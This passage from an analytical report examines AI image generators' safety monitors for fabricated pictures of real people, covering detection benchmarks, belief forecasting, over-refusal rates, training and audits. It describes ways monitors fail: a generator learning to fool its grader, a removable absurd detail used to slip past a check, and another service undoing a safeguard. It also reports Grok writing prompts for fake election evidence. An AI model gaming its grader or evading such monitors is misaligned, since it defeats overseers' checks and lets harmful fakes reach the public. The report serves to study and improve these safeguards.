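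Software also has trouble with contradictions that depend on who is present. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 AI models on edited versions of famous photographs and other well-known images. Most of the edits contradicted a single recorded fact, for example by adding someone who had died before the event. The models were asked whether each image was authentic and why. The best performer, Gemini-3.8-Flash, identified what didn't belong or the contradicted fact for 79.2% of edits involving objects but only 27.5% of those involving people. For GPT-5.6 the figures were 54.8% and 5.8%. Some of the gap may come from companies discouraging their models from naming people by their faces.

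Familiar pictures cause a further problem because a model may answer from its training data instead of from what the image shows. When Bao and colleagues replaced a public figure in a famous photograph with a synthetic face, 62.1% of Kimi-K3's answers still named the original person. Giving models the true event and date helped them catch forgeries on factual grounds only after the researchers cropped away the familiar composition, and all 21 models tested this way improved. A service could therefore run its monitor on the edited part of an uploaded photograph separately, as well as on the whole picture.

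Missing these edits is a failure for a fact-checker, but it may not be for software that predicts what viewers will believe, because few viewers know when George Orwell died either.

### A forecast for each audience

Step 4 should produce a forecast for each audience instead of a single label. In the example, 15% of Vale's supporters and 60% of opponents would believe the envelope picture, so a label of "plausible" or "implausible" would reflect only one group's view. A majority vote also loses information, because a picture that fools 35% of viewers and one that fools 5% both count as "not believed".

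Average ratings can also hide disagreement among viewers, as they did for the fake Tyson picture. So ideally the software would predict how many viewers would give each answer, from "definitely happened" to "definitely did not".

Such forecasts are useful only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that pictures with a forecast of 35% do fool about 35% of viewers. A company could check this in three steps:

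1. The software forecasts a belief rate for each of a large set of test images.
2. New viewers see the images without any hint that they might be fake, and say what they think they are looking at.
3. Researchers group the images by forecast and compare each group's forecast with its measured belief rate.

Here is an invented result for 1,000 images:

| Forecast | Images | Measured belief rate | Gap in points |
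|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 4% | 1 |
| 35% | 300 | 45% | 10 |
| 70% | 100 | 60% | 10 |

The average gap, weighted by the number of images in each range, is 4.6 points. This measure is called the *expected calibration error*. However, the gap is ten points in the range that includes scenes like the envelope. The company would also have to repeat the check for each audience, because forecasts that are too low for Vale's supporters and too high for opponents can cancel out in the combined average.

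A good test of the software measures both its calibration and how well it ranks pictures from least to most believable. Software that forecast 21.9% for every picture in this set would be perfectly calibrated, since that is the overall average, but it would give the dragon and the envelope the same probability.

Measuring belief accurately requires many viewers. If 40% of an audience would believe a picture, an estimate from four viewers will typically be off by about 24 percentage points. Getting within five points, with 95% confidence, requires about 370 viewers for each picture and each audience.

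### How well models predict belief

Researchers have started to build software that predicts what people will believe, with modest results. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, asked people in the United States, India and Singapore whether they believed various online posts, then trained a system called T-Lens to predict their answers. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with people's belief, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Given one post that people tended to believe and one that they didn't, T-Lens would rank them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o without special training did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.33 and a correct ranking 67% of the time.

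Only three to five people rated each post, so some of the apparent error may come from the ratings rather than the software. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4o. A greater concern for an image service is that the correlation for belief fell from 0.40 to 0.23 when Shen and colleagues removed the text from the posts. The service has the user's prompt, but not the caption people will eventually read.

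Predicting what a particular audience will find plausible is also difficult. *BeliefSim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to predict whether individual Americans would judge a written claim true. Adding only a demographic detail, such as age or education, made the predictions worse on average. Adding typical survey answers from the person's group raised accuracy from 56.8% to 65.6% on one set of claims and from 88.9% to 90.9% on another. These gains are somewhat overstated, because they are the results for whichever category of survey questions worked best.

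In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave language models the profiles of 1,571 people from three surveys in the United States and South Korea. They asked the models to answer as those people would, then compared the whole distributions of simulated and real answers. The simulated answers correlated moderately with the real ones, but the models gave too much weight to people's attitudes and very little to whom those people talked to. Choi and colleagues conclude that such simulations are better for studying how models differ from people than for replacing people. If the same bias applies to pictures, software would exaggerate the gap between Vale's supporters and opponents.

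### Why checking a photograph is a different task

Many people already ask chatbots whether a picture is real, so there is more evidence on how well chatbots answer that question than on how well they predict whether people will believe a picture. That evidence shows that chatbots mostly do poorly at telling whether a picture is real.

In the test that included Pope Leo, the Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten genuine news photographs and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer. Every chatbot labelled at least one of the photographs AI-generated, and one labelled six of them that way.

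GPT-5 made one of these mistakes about a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza. Its search had not found the photograph in any news outlet, and its explanation was that such a striking scene would have appeared in the press if it were real. This is the social verification that Habgood-Coote describes, and it is sound reasoning for a public event. It failed here because news outlets had published the photograph and the search missed it.

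More recently, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of its 2026 trial, and some persisted after it had published a correction. It didn't say how many questions it had asked, so the error rate is unknown. OpenAI objected that the trial reached its model through a channel for developers and supplied links to posts instead of the pictures. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. These objections are relevant to current consumer products, but less so to a safety monitor, which a company might well build on a smaller or older model to save money.

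The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran its own tests between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false written claims about elections. But most chatbots misjudged fake election images, video and audio, sometimes including images they had generated themselves. They still failed in a follow-up test after California's AI Transparency Act took effect. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots weren't looking for the marks that the act requires.

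NewsGuard found something similar with video. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that three leading chatbots failed to recognise clips from OpenAI's Sora in 78% to 95% of prompts unless the clips carried a watermark.

None of this measures how well software could apply a plausibility rule, which requires estimating how many people would believe a fabricated image. A verifier checks whether an event happened, but that is usually clear already because the user has asked the image service to invent the scene. A perfect verifier would label both the dragon and the envelope false, so it couldn't help the service choose between them. Borah and colleagues found that the models that were best at judging whether claims were true weren't always best at predicting what people would say.

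The poor results still matter because both tasks require software to recognise people and find current facts. A chatbot's wrong answer can also make a fake more believable. In the Philippines, people were looking for Elizaldy Co, a former lawmaker charged in a corruption case, when a picture appeared to show him in Portugal. According to NDTV, they asked Google's AI mode about the picture and got the answer that it was authentic, although a Google tool had generated it. The share of people who believe a scene like the envelope now depends partly on the answers chatbots give.

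### Software that looks for jokes

A service that wants to allow believable satire, such as the picture of Vale with the empty lunchbox, needs software that can recognise a joke. Most of the closest research is on sarcasm in posts that combine words and pictures. In *MMSD3.0* (2025), models given only the text did better than models given only the images, which suggests that most of the sarcasm is in the words. General models such as GPT-4o performed only modestly on posts with several images.

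This is discouraging for pictures that have to work without a caption. The lunchbox joke depends on how Vale voted, and the vote may not appear in either the prompt or the picture. Sarcasm is also narrower than satire, because it means the opposite of what is literally said, and the dragon picture contains no statement to reverse.

The usual form of the task doesn't fit either. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Understand Multimodal Sarcasm?* (2025) defines detection as a yes-or-no answer for each post, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how many people miss the joke. *SatireDecoder* (2025) is closer because it deals with satirical images, but it is designed to help models understand them. Software could explain the lunchbox picture flawlessly and still fail to predict that a third of viewers would take it for a real photo opportunity.

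### What current monitors catch

Companies already run monitors that enforce other rules, and OpenAI has published figures for one. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an earlier version of its image model, describes a test that used prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader decided which images broke the rules, and OpenAI then calculated *recall*, the share of those images that its checks had caught. The model has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons about the request before drawing.

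| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the check on images | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The thinking mode has lower recall but isn't less safe overall. It turns many harmful requests into harmless pictures before the monitor has to act, and in both modes fewer than 1% of all the images were violations that got through. The requests that still produce harmful pictures are presumably subtler, which would explain why the check on prompts catches fewer than half of them.

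These figures cover every category in OpenAI's policy, including violence and sexual content. A monitor can recognise a nude without any information about the senator's reputation, so recall for plausible fabrications could be much lower. The result also depends on the grader, since a violation that it failed to flag doesn't count as a miss. The card gives no general figure for *over-refusal*, the blocking of requests that the policy permits.

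Public safety tests may not fill these gaps. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) lists as risks both caricatures that mock political leaders and clearly identifiable images of Trump, even official portraits. A monitor could score well on those categories by blocking every picture of a politician, including the dragon picture.

### Why most blocks could be mistakes

Over-refusal matters because harmful requests are probably a small minority. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 2% of them for harmful, plausible fabrications, and its monitor detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the other requests.

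| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and plausible | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 49,000 | 931,000 |

The monitor blocks 67,000 requests, but only 18,000 of those blocks, or about 27%, are right. The rest affect people who have done nothing wrong. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for half the blocks to be right, and to about 0.2% for nine in ten to be right.

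The false alarm rate may be higher than 5%. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five AI image detectors in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*. The detectors mislabeled 13.33% of authentic pictures as AI-generated, and one mislabeled 40%. Detecting AI images is a different task from judging plausibility, but at a false alarm rate of 13.33%, only about 12% of the blocks in this example would be right.

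The service can improve these odds by running the plausibility test only on requests for pictures of real people. If there are 100,000 such requests, including all 20,000 harmful ones, a 5% false alarm rate produces 4,000 wrong blocks instead of 49,000, and about 82% of blocks are right. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a monitor is unlikely to flag a picture that shows no real person, so most of its false alarms probably come from pictures of real people already.

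The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the service does next. If it offers a cartoon instead of refusing, those 49,000 users still get a picture. A cartoon may be good enough for a birthday card, but it would spoil a joke that depends on looking like a press photograph.

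## How a model could be trained to follow a plausibility rule

A service that adopted a plausibility rule would have to train its safety monitor to recognise requests that the rule restricts, and its *generating system* (the image model and the language model that prepares prompts for it) to respond well to those requests. Both learn from examples, so most of the work is choosing the examples.

### The written rule and its worked cases

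The company first has to write a rule that its staff would all apply in the same way. For public figures, a draft might combine the limits already suggested for consent and satire. The model would refuse sexual or humiliating pictures made without consent, make visibly impossible scenes as asked, put a visible mark on believable scenes that are harmless or exaggerate known conduct, and draw new accusations as cartoons.

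People will still disagree about what counts as an exaggeration, but worked cases can narrow the disagreement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, shows how to write them. Under its privacy rule, a model should give a user in Toronto the phone number of the mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number. The document also counts refusing to give the office number as a violation, so the example shows the limits of the rule.

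Worked examples teach a model little when the answers are obvious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in October 2026 have "overdetermined answers" and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. A plausibility policy that covered only the dragon and the nude would have the same problem. It should also include the lunchbox picture twice, once where Vale had voted to end free school meals and once where Vale had voted to keep them.

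OpenAI's rule on likenesses is in its usage policies. The privacy rule in the 2025 Model Spec covers information, not pictures, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) doesn't mention likenesses in its summary of the October 2026 changes. It does report OpenAI's statement that its models don't yet fully reflect the spec, so a company can't assume that a model will follow a rule just because the rule is written down.

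### One contrast pair in full

A *contrast pair* is two requests that differ only in the feature under test. The pair below keeps the person, place and style the same and changes the event. With each request, the monitor also receives the facts that Vale is a sitting senator and faces no charges. The ratings are invented.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A photorealistic picture of Senator Vale in a car park at night, taking an envelope of cash from a stranger | A photorealistic picture of Senator Vale in a car park at night, climbing onto a dragon |
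| Belief rate, supporters | 15% | 1% |
| Belief rate, opponents | 60% | 1% |
| Belief rate, no opinion of Vale | 35% | 1% |
| Belief rate, viewers abroad | 45% | 1% |
| Damage if believed | 8 out of 10 | 1 out of 10 |
| Monitor's answer | restrict: a believable new accusation | allow: visibly impossible and not humiliating |
| Generating system's answer | a cartoon, with a sentence explaining the change | the picture as asked, with hidden marks of origin |

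Pairs like this one help keep the monitor from refusing every request that names a famous person. If most harmful examples in the training data name politicians and most harmless ones don't, the name alone usually predicts the right answer, and the monitor may never learn to use the event. In this pair, the name doesn't predict the right answer, so a monitor that reacts to names alone scores zero if the company gives credit only for getting both requests right.

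The envelope scene is more damaging than the dragon scene as well as more believable, so a monitor could pass by looking for crimes instead of judging plausibility. The company therefore needs a third request, for a scene that nearly everyone would believe and nobody would mind, such as Vale taking a ticket from the car park's machine. The right response to that request is to make the picture with a visible mark.

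Other pairs keep the event the same and change the person. Sometimes the answer should change too, as with the lunchbox picture if Vale and Senator Oakes voted differently on school meals. The service should draw the envelope cartoon of either senator, even though more viewers would believe that Vale took a bribe. The monitor has to learn from such pairs that different forecasts of what viewers will believe can lead to the same decision.

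### Whose ratings count

Belief rates should come from ordinary viewers who see the picture without any hint that it may be fake. People who know the rule well should decide whether a request breaks it, but they are poor judges of belief because they already know that every picture they see is a fabrication.

The panel of viewers can introduce a political bias. Suppose 70% of the panel opposes Vale's party and 30% supports it. With the belief rates in the table, the panel's average for the envelope is 46.5%. If the panel saw the same scene with a senator from the other party, and loyalties reversed, the average would be 28.5%. A monitor that restricted accusations with an average belief rate above 40% would protect senators from Vale's party but not the other party, although supporters of both had behaved identically.

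Giving each side equal weight fixes the problem in this example, since both averages become 37.5%. The company can also train on mirrored pairs that swap the senators' parties and require the same decision for both. Neither remedy helps if one side's raters say they believe a picture in order to get it blocked. Asking raters open questions about what the picture shows is therefore safer than asking them directly whether it is real.

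For each person shown, the company also needs raters from that person's own country and some from elsewhere. Most viewers abroad know little about a national politician, and they may disagree with viewers at home about how damaging an image is, as with the deepfake of a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini.

Large panels would be expensive. With about 370 viewers for each picture and audience, 2,000 pairs of pictures and four audiences would require nearly six million answers. Training can work with far fewer, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of pictures. Ten viewers per picture and audience would mean 160,000 answers, and the company could reserve the large panels for test pictures.

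Collecting the ratings can do harm too. To find out how many people believe the envelope picture, the company has to make it and show it to people without a warning. Telling them the truth afterwards may not undo the effect, as the experiment on Pelosi and Buma suggests. The company could use invented politicians with short biographies for most of the training set and real ones only for a small check. But a reputation someone has just read about may affect belief less than one they have known for years.

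### Training the monitor and the generating system

The monitor learns belief rates by forecasting the share of viewers who will believe each picture, as a number between 0 and 1. The training software compares the forecast with each viewer's answer, counting belief as 1 and disbelief as 0, and squares the difference to get the penalty. If 35% of viewers believe a picture, a forecast of 0.35 has an average penalty of about 0.23, compared with 0.32 for a forecast of 0.05 and 0.53 for 0.90. The average penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true share, even if most viewers disbelieve the picture.

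The monitor also has to learn to apply the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company trained Safety Reasoner, the internal model that checks its generated images and Sora videos, to do this. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. It rewarded Safety Reasoner for matching correct judgements from human experts.

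The generating system can learn in a similar way from a *grader*, a separate model that reads the request, the facts and the written rule, looks at the finished picture, and gives a score. The company has to choose the scores. Here is an invented set for clothed public figures:

| Response | If the rule permits the request | If the rule restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the picture as asked | 1 | −10 |
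| Offers a cartoon | 0.3 | 1 |
| Refuses | −1 | 0 |

With these scores, refusing is never the best choice, which should reduce over-refusal. But the system will draw a cartoon whenever it estimates more than about a 6% chance that the rule restricts the request. At a 10% chance, making the picture as asked scores −0.1 on average and the cartoon scores 0.37. Many users who wanted a harmless photographic joke would get a drawing. Changing the −10 to −3 raises the threshold to about 15%, but the system would then make more harmful pictures. The company should also train on many permitted requests that resemble restricted ones, and count unnecessary cartoons separately, because they wouldn't be included in a count of refusals.

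The grader makes mistakes as well. In its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI had its grader judge each image ten times and used the consensus. Repetition removes some random errors, but a bias in the grader can affect all ten judgements. Using one model as both grader and monitor would be risky for a similar reason, because the generating system could learn to make pictures that the grader wrongly accepts, and the monitor would then miss them too.

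### Altering a request instead of refusing it

Safe transformation keeps as much of the request as the policy allows. For the envelope scene, it could work like this:

1. The language model reads the request and recognises a believable new accusation.
2. It separates the user's point, that Vale is corrupt, from the feature that would make the picture look like evidence, its photographic style.
3. It writes a new prompt for a cartoon of the same scene.
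4. The image model draws the cartoon, and the service tells the user what it changed.

OpenAI has published figures that suggest this kind of training works. In its test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, 22.0% of the images generated in instant mode broke its policy before any blocking, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones.

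But the modes differ in other ways too. Thinking mode reasons about the request, can search the web and can make several images from one prompt. OpenAI didn't test a thinking mode without the transformation training. It also ran the prompts more often in thinking mode, because the first run produced so few violations. The 6,944 images from that mode aren't a whole multiple of the 3,112 prompts, so some prompts probably counted more than others. Transformation may well explain most of the drop, but the test can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

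Very few harmful pictures got past all the checks in either mode, so the main benefit of thinking mode was that fewer requests ended in a block. The checks caught violations in about 21% of all images in instant mode and 6% in thinking mode. But a "safe" image could also have ignored the user's point, and the test didn't measure how useful the altered pictures were.

OpenAI tested one of the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5 and got a safe picture from 90.4% of political prompts but only 10.4% of sexual ones, most of which were blocked. This may be because the model can change the style of a political picture and keep its accusation, while removing the nudity from a requested nude leaves little of the request. In the category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, 74.5% of prompts produced a safe picture, 23.9% were blocked and 1.64% produced an unsafe picture.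 That category also covers religious satire and attempts to trick the software, so these figures don't show how well the system handles fabrications alone.

### When the news changes

A company can train a rule into the monitor or give the monitor a written policy each time it checks content. A conventional classifier, which sorts content into categories, is trained on thousands of labelled examples but not on the policy behind them, so the company has to retrain it whenever the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released for anyone to download in October 2025, take the policy as input along with the content and output a verdict and their reasoning, so a company can change the rule by editing the text.

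The flexible method isn't always more accurate. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. In a test described in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), models had to apply several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of cases entirely right, and Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. One wrong verdict made a whole case wrong, so accuracy on any one policy would be higher. Reading and reasoning also take computing power, and in some launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total.

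Editing the policy also doesn't update the monitor's knowledge of events. Suppose Vale, who voted to end free school meals, later votes to restore them. The rule about exaggerating known conduct hasn't changed, but the lunchbox picture is now misleading. A trained classifier could keep allowing it until the company collected new examples. A monitor that reads its policy at run time could change its answer within minutes, but only if someone gave it the news. Without web access, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model answered 29.7% of a set of questions about people correctly and 51.1% incorrectly.

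The run-time method therefore handles news better if the monitor also receives a short, dated list of facts about the person. Under the draft rule, though, much news wouldn't change the decision. If prosecutors charged Vale with corruption, more people would believe the envelope picture, but the service would draw a cartoon either way.

A service can combine the methods. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content and Safety Reasoner to examine it. For fabrications, a classifier could pick out requests for images of real people, and a slower model could check them against the policy and the facts. The gpt-oss-safeguard models handle only text, so they could check a prompt but not the finished image.

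Developers can read the model's reasoning to find out which sentence of the policy it misunderstood. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning may contain invented material, including policy language that doesn't match the policy the model was given.

### Absurd details that a user can remove

A monitor trained on many harmless images of dragons may learn to treat any image with a dragon as harmless. A user could then ask for the envelope scene with a small dragon in the background and crop the dragon out afterwards. The generating system might also learn to add dragons without being asked, if a careless grader scores those images higher.

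The remedy is to train on pairs in which the absurd detail doesn't change the right answer. The model should draw the envelope scene as a cartoon with or without the sleeping dragon. The monitor can also check several crops of the finished picture and base its decision on the most believable one. A crop can remove a dragon in the corner and leave the whole bribe, but if Vale is riding the dragon, no crop leaves a believable accusation.

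Cropping won't reveal every trick, since a user can also paint over a detail or ask another tool to turn a cartoon back into a photograph. A company launching the rule could therefore apply it strictly at first and relax it later, as OpenAI often does with new models. To know when to relax it, the company would need people to review a random sample of what the monitor blocked, because not every user who is wrongly blocked will complain.

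### New people and later dates

A monitor can score well on familiar pairs by memorising them. To find out whether it has learned the rule, the company should keep some people, including obscure ones, out of the training set and test the monitor on them. Both halves of a pair must go in the same set. If the monitor had trained on Vale's envelope, a test on Vale's dragon would be too easy.

The company should hold out dates as well, for example by training on news up to June and testing on requests and ratings from July to September. The test period has to be later than anything in the model's original training data, or the model may already know the news. Here are invented results, counting a pair only if the monitor gets both halves right:

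| Test | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| People and dates from the training set | 92% |
| New people, same dates | 84% |
| New people, later dates | 66% |
| New people, later dates, with a list of current facts | 81% |

The first drop suggests that the monitor had memorised something about the people in its training set. The second is larger, but most of it disappears when the monitor receives current facts, so the main problem was outdated information. If the last score had stayed near 66%, the monitor would probably not have been using the list. The company would then need pairs with the same person and event that differ only in the facts.

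## How such a rule could be audited

A company can test its own monitor on people and dates that it kept out of training, but the public has to trust the company's account of the result. Outsiders can run a cruder test by sending requests to the finished service and recording the responses. Journalists and campaign groups have done this several times since 2024. They mostly wanted to know how often a service would illustrate a falsehood, so their results are little help in judging whether it treats plausible and implausible fabrications differently.

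### Six generators, tested twice

The Brennan Center tested image generators between February and August 2026, in the same study that tested chatbots on false election claims. Lawrence Norden, one of its authors, explains the method in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for fake evidence of familiar election conspiracy theories. Most chatbots declined, but Grok wrote the prompts. The researchers then tried them on the image tools, and every tool produced at least some deceptive pictures. In October they ran the prompts again. Ahmed describes several changes:

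| | First tests | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, election fraud scenes | occasional realistic fakes | cartoons |
| ChatGPT slow mode, fake government memo | offered a copy marked as fictional and would not remove the mark | refused |
| ChatGPT fast mode, same memo | removed the mark on request | drew a cartoon |
| Gemini | visible watermark | no visible watermark |
| Meta AI, fake executive order on mail voting | refused | made it, with some garbled text |

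Gemini's pictures had also become more realistic, though they still carried an invisible watermark, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Of the six generators, one had improved significantly, two had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the rest had changed little. The title of the Brennan Center's own article, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), suggests a less mixed result.

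Running the same prompts in April and October was a good way to look for change, but the result for a single prompt can mislead because image services don't always give the same answer. If Meta AI refused the executive order prompt half the time in both months, researchers who tried it once each month would still have a 25% chance of getting a refusal in April and a picture in October.

Auditors should inspect the pictures a service produces as well as count its refusals, and they should test whether another service can easily undo its safeguards. When asked to show someone tampering with mail ballots, the generator Runway drew the scene with ordinary letters instead. The researchers uploaded that picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back on request. Ahmed concludes that refusing outright may sometimes be better than altering the picture. For the envelope scene, the service could instead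 make the cartoon differ from the photograph in more than one small detail.

ChatGPT's switch to cartoons matches what the draft plausibility rule would require for a believable new accusation. But a limit on photorealism, or a rule that turned every election request into a drawing, would also produce cartoons. None of the published examples is a scene that nobody would believe, so they can't show which explanation is right.

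Most of the examples also show invented people or documents, so they aren't fabrications of real people. However, Norden said that the tools sometimes added government seals and real officials that the researchers hadn't asked for.

### Thirty false claims out of thirty

Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tested Nano Banana Pro for NewsGuard within two weeks of its release. They took 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, five from each of six areas, including health, US politics and Russian influence operations. They wrote one short prompt for each claim, and the model illustrated all 30 on the first attempt.

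In three cases the model added convincing details that the prompt hadn't mentioned. One prompt described a news broadcast about an invented assassination threat without naming a presenter, and the model drew a real one, Nicolle Wallace. A check on the prompt couldn't have found Wallace's name, so both the service and its auditors have to identify the people in the finished picture.

If NewsGuard had drawn its claims at random from all such claims, thirty out of thirty would be compatible with a true rate as low as 88%. Only nine prompts involved public figures, and nine out of nine would be compatible with a rate as low as 66%. But the claims weren't a random draw, because NewsGuard chose them partly because a picture could plausibly support them.

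Still, a service that strictly followed a plausibility rule would have restricted many of these pictures, so Google evidently wasn't applying one to this kind of request in late 2025. If it had refused every request, the cause could have been a plausibility rule, a ban on public figures or a filter for anything political. A test made up entirely of believable falsehoods can therefore show that a service lacks a plausibility rule, but not that it has one.

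### What the tests of 2024 left out

The earlier tests had the same limit, and they covered models and policies that companies have since replaced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried 40 prompts about the US presidential election on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Image Creator. Midjourney failed most of its tests and soon became much stricter. If the Center had rerun the prompts, Midjourney would probably have scored much better, but the score would not have reflected the harmless pictures it now refused.

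In another early comparison, NewsGuard gave 20 false claims to three image generators. Grok illustrated 16 of them, Midjourney nine and OpenAI's DALL-E two. Using identical prompts made the comparison fair, but the test couldn't show which company also refused the most satire.

An audit can also compare a company's behaviour with its promises. In January 2024 OpenAI said that DALL-E would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. The research group AlgorithmWatch then tested popular generators before that year's European elections. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that two of the largest providers weren't following safety measures they had recently announced. Auditors don't need a theory of harm for this kind of audit, because the company has set the standard. But the promise has to stay public. In Munich in 2024, AI companies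 made a joint pledge on elections, and Norden said in August 2026 that the pledge's website seemed to have disappeared.

Researchers who tested three services weekly before the 2024 US election found little consistency between the services or over time. They recorded rewritten prompts as well as blocked ones, which mattered because the companies intervened in different ways. Stability AI seemed to rely on blocking, while OpenAI blocked some prompts and removed elected officials' names from others before passing them to its image model. Someone who looked only at the pictures might have thought the model had tried to depict the politician and produced a poor likeness.

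Auditors measuring consistency should report how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If two services each blocked 10% of prompts at random, they would still agree on 82% of them, because they would both allow most prompts.

### One unsafe picture in 282

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5, published in September 2026, look far better than any of these outside results. OpenAI tested the models with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. The table shows the share of those prompts that ended with the user seeing an unsafe image. Sunburst and Flare are the two new models.

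| | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| "Other" | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

The percentages for political prompts are consistent with a set of 282 prompts and one unsafe picture from Sunburst, two from Flare and three from the older model. With one failure in 282, the true rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 2%. The drop from three failures to one could easily be due to chance, and OpenAI reports that none of the differences in unsafe pictures was statistically significant.

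The second row matters more for fabrications, which OpenAI counts under "Other" together with religious satire and several unrelated kinds of request. The percentages in that row are consistent with about 914 prompts, 15 of which led Sunburst to show an unsafe picture. If 100 of those prompts asked for fabrications, the failure rate for fabrications could be anywhere from zero to 15%, depending on how many of the 15 failures were among them, and the published figure would be the same.

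OpenAI's political result is also hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's finding that the company's new generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time. The results can both be accurate, because the tests used different prompts and different measures. OpenAI counted pictures that broke its own policy, while NewsGuard counted pictures that supported a false claim. OpenAI might not count a picture that supports a false claim, particularly if its automated grader failed to identify the claim as false. An outside auditor could help settle the matter by having the same human judges assess both sets of pictures against a written definition of failure.

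OpenAI's test also can't measure over-refusal, because every prompt was an attempt to get a forbidden picture. A service that blocked every request would have shown no unsafe pictures.

### Four services with the same score

An auditor sends five requests about Senator Vale to each of four hypothetical services. The first service blocks every picture of a politician, the second allows politicians only in cartoons, the third blocks anything that shows a crime, and the fourth follows the draft plausibility rule.

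| | Blocks politicians | Cartoons only | Blocks crimes | Plausibility rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo: taking an envelope of cash | restrict | restrict | restrict | restrict |
| Photo: riding a dragon | restrict | restrict | make | make |
| Photo: taking a parking ticket | restrict | restrict | make | make with a mark |
| Photo: robbing a bank on the Moon | restrict | restrict | restrict | make |
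| Cartoon: taking an envelope of cash | restrict | make | restrict | make |

All four services restrict the envelope photograph, so an audit that used only scenes like that would give them identical scores. The dragon rules out the first two services but can't separate the crime filter from the plausibility rule. Any of the last three requests can separate them, and the bank robbery is the clearest test because it shows a crime that nobody would believe.

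Earlier tests of public figures varied only some of the factors this table varies. The Tow Center's protest test, reported in CJR, compared people in one setting, and NewsGuard's Epstein test compared five politicians in scenes that may not have matched.

### Building a fair set of requests

Auditors could start from these five scenes, add believable satire such as the lunchbox picture, and write versions of each for many politicians. Independent raters, rather than the auditors, should judge how believable each scene is. They can work from written descriptions, so nobody has to make a fake photograph of a bribe. The raters should include supporters and opponents of each politician. They should also rate how damaging each scene would be, so that the auditors can match believable and unbelievable scenes that would do similar harm. A smaller experiment with pictures of invented politicians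 could check whether the ratings predict what people believe when they see an image.

Auditors need a written policy to determine which requests the service should permit, because ratings of belief don't establish this. They should use the company's policy, or their own if the company has none, and have at least two judges apply it without knowing how the service responded. They should separately report cases where the judges disagree, since a response can hardly be counted as wrong when the judges couldn't agree on the right one.

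Auditors should also pair senators from different parties who are similarly famous. If they compare a famous senator from one party with an obscure one from another, a difference in refusals could come from fame rather than party. They should include mayors and councillors whom the model may barely recognise, and test in several countries, using the local language and local accounts. For private people, volunteers can supply their own photographs and agree in writing to the scenes.

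Refusals are only one possible outcome. Two people who don't know which service produced a result should sort it into one of these groups:

- the picture as asked
- the picture with a visible mark
- a cartoon or other change of style
- a picture with an important detail missing
- a picture of the wrong person
- a refusal, or no answer

Suppose an audit produced these invented results, counting everything except the picture as asked or with a mark as restricted:

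| Share of requests restricted | Vale's party | Oakes's party |
|---|---|---|
| Believable new accusations | 90% | 70% |
| Visibly impossible scenes | 10% | 10% |
| Believable satire of known conduct | 45% | 15% |

If the scenes were equally damaging, the gap between the first two rows suggests a rule that depends on whether people would believe the image. But the service applies the rule unevenly. It protects Vale's party more from false accusations and blocks three times as much permitted satire about that party. An overall refusal rate would have hidden both problems, because blocking too much satire would have looked like greater safety.

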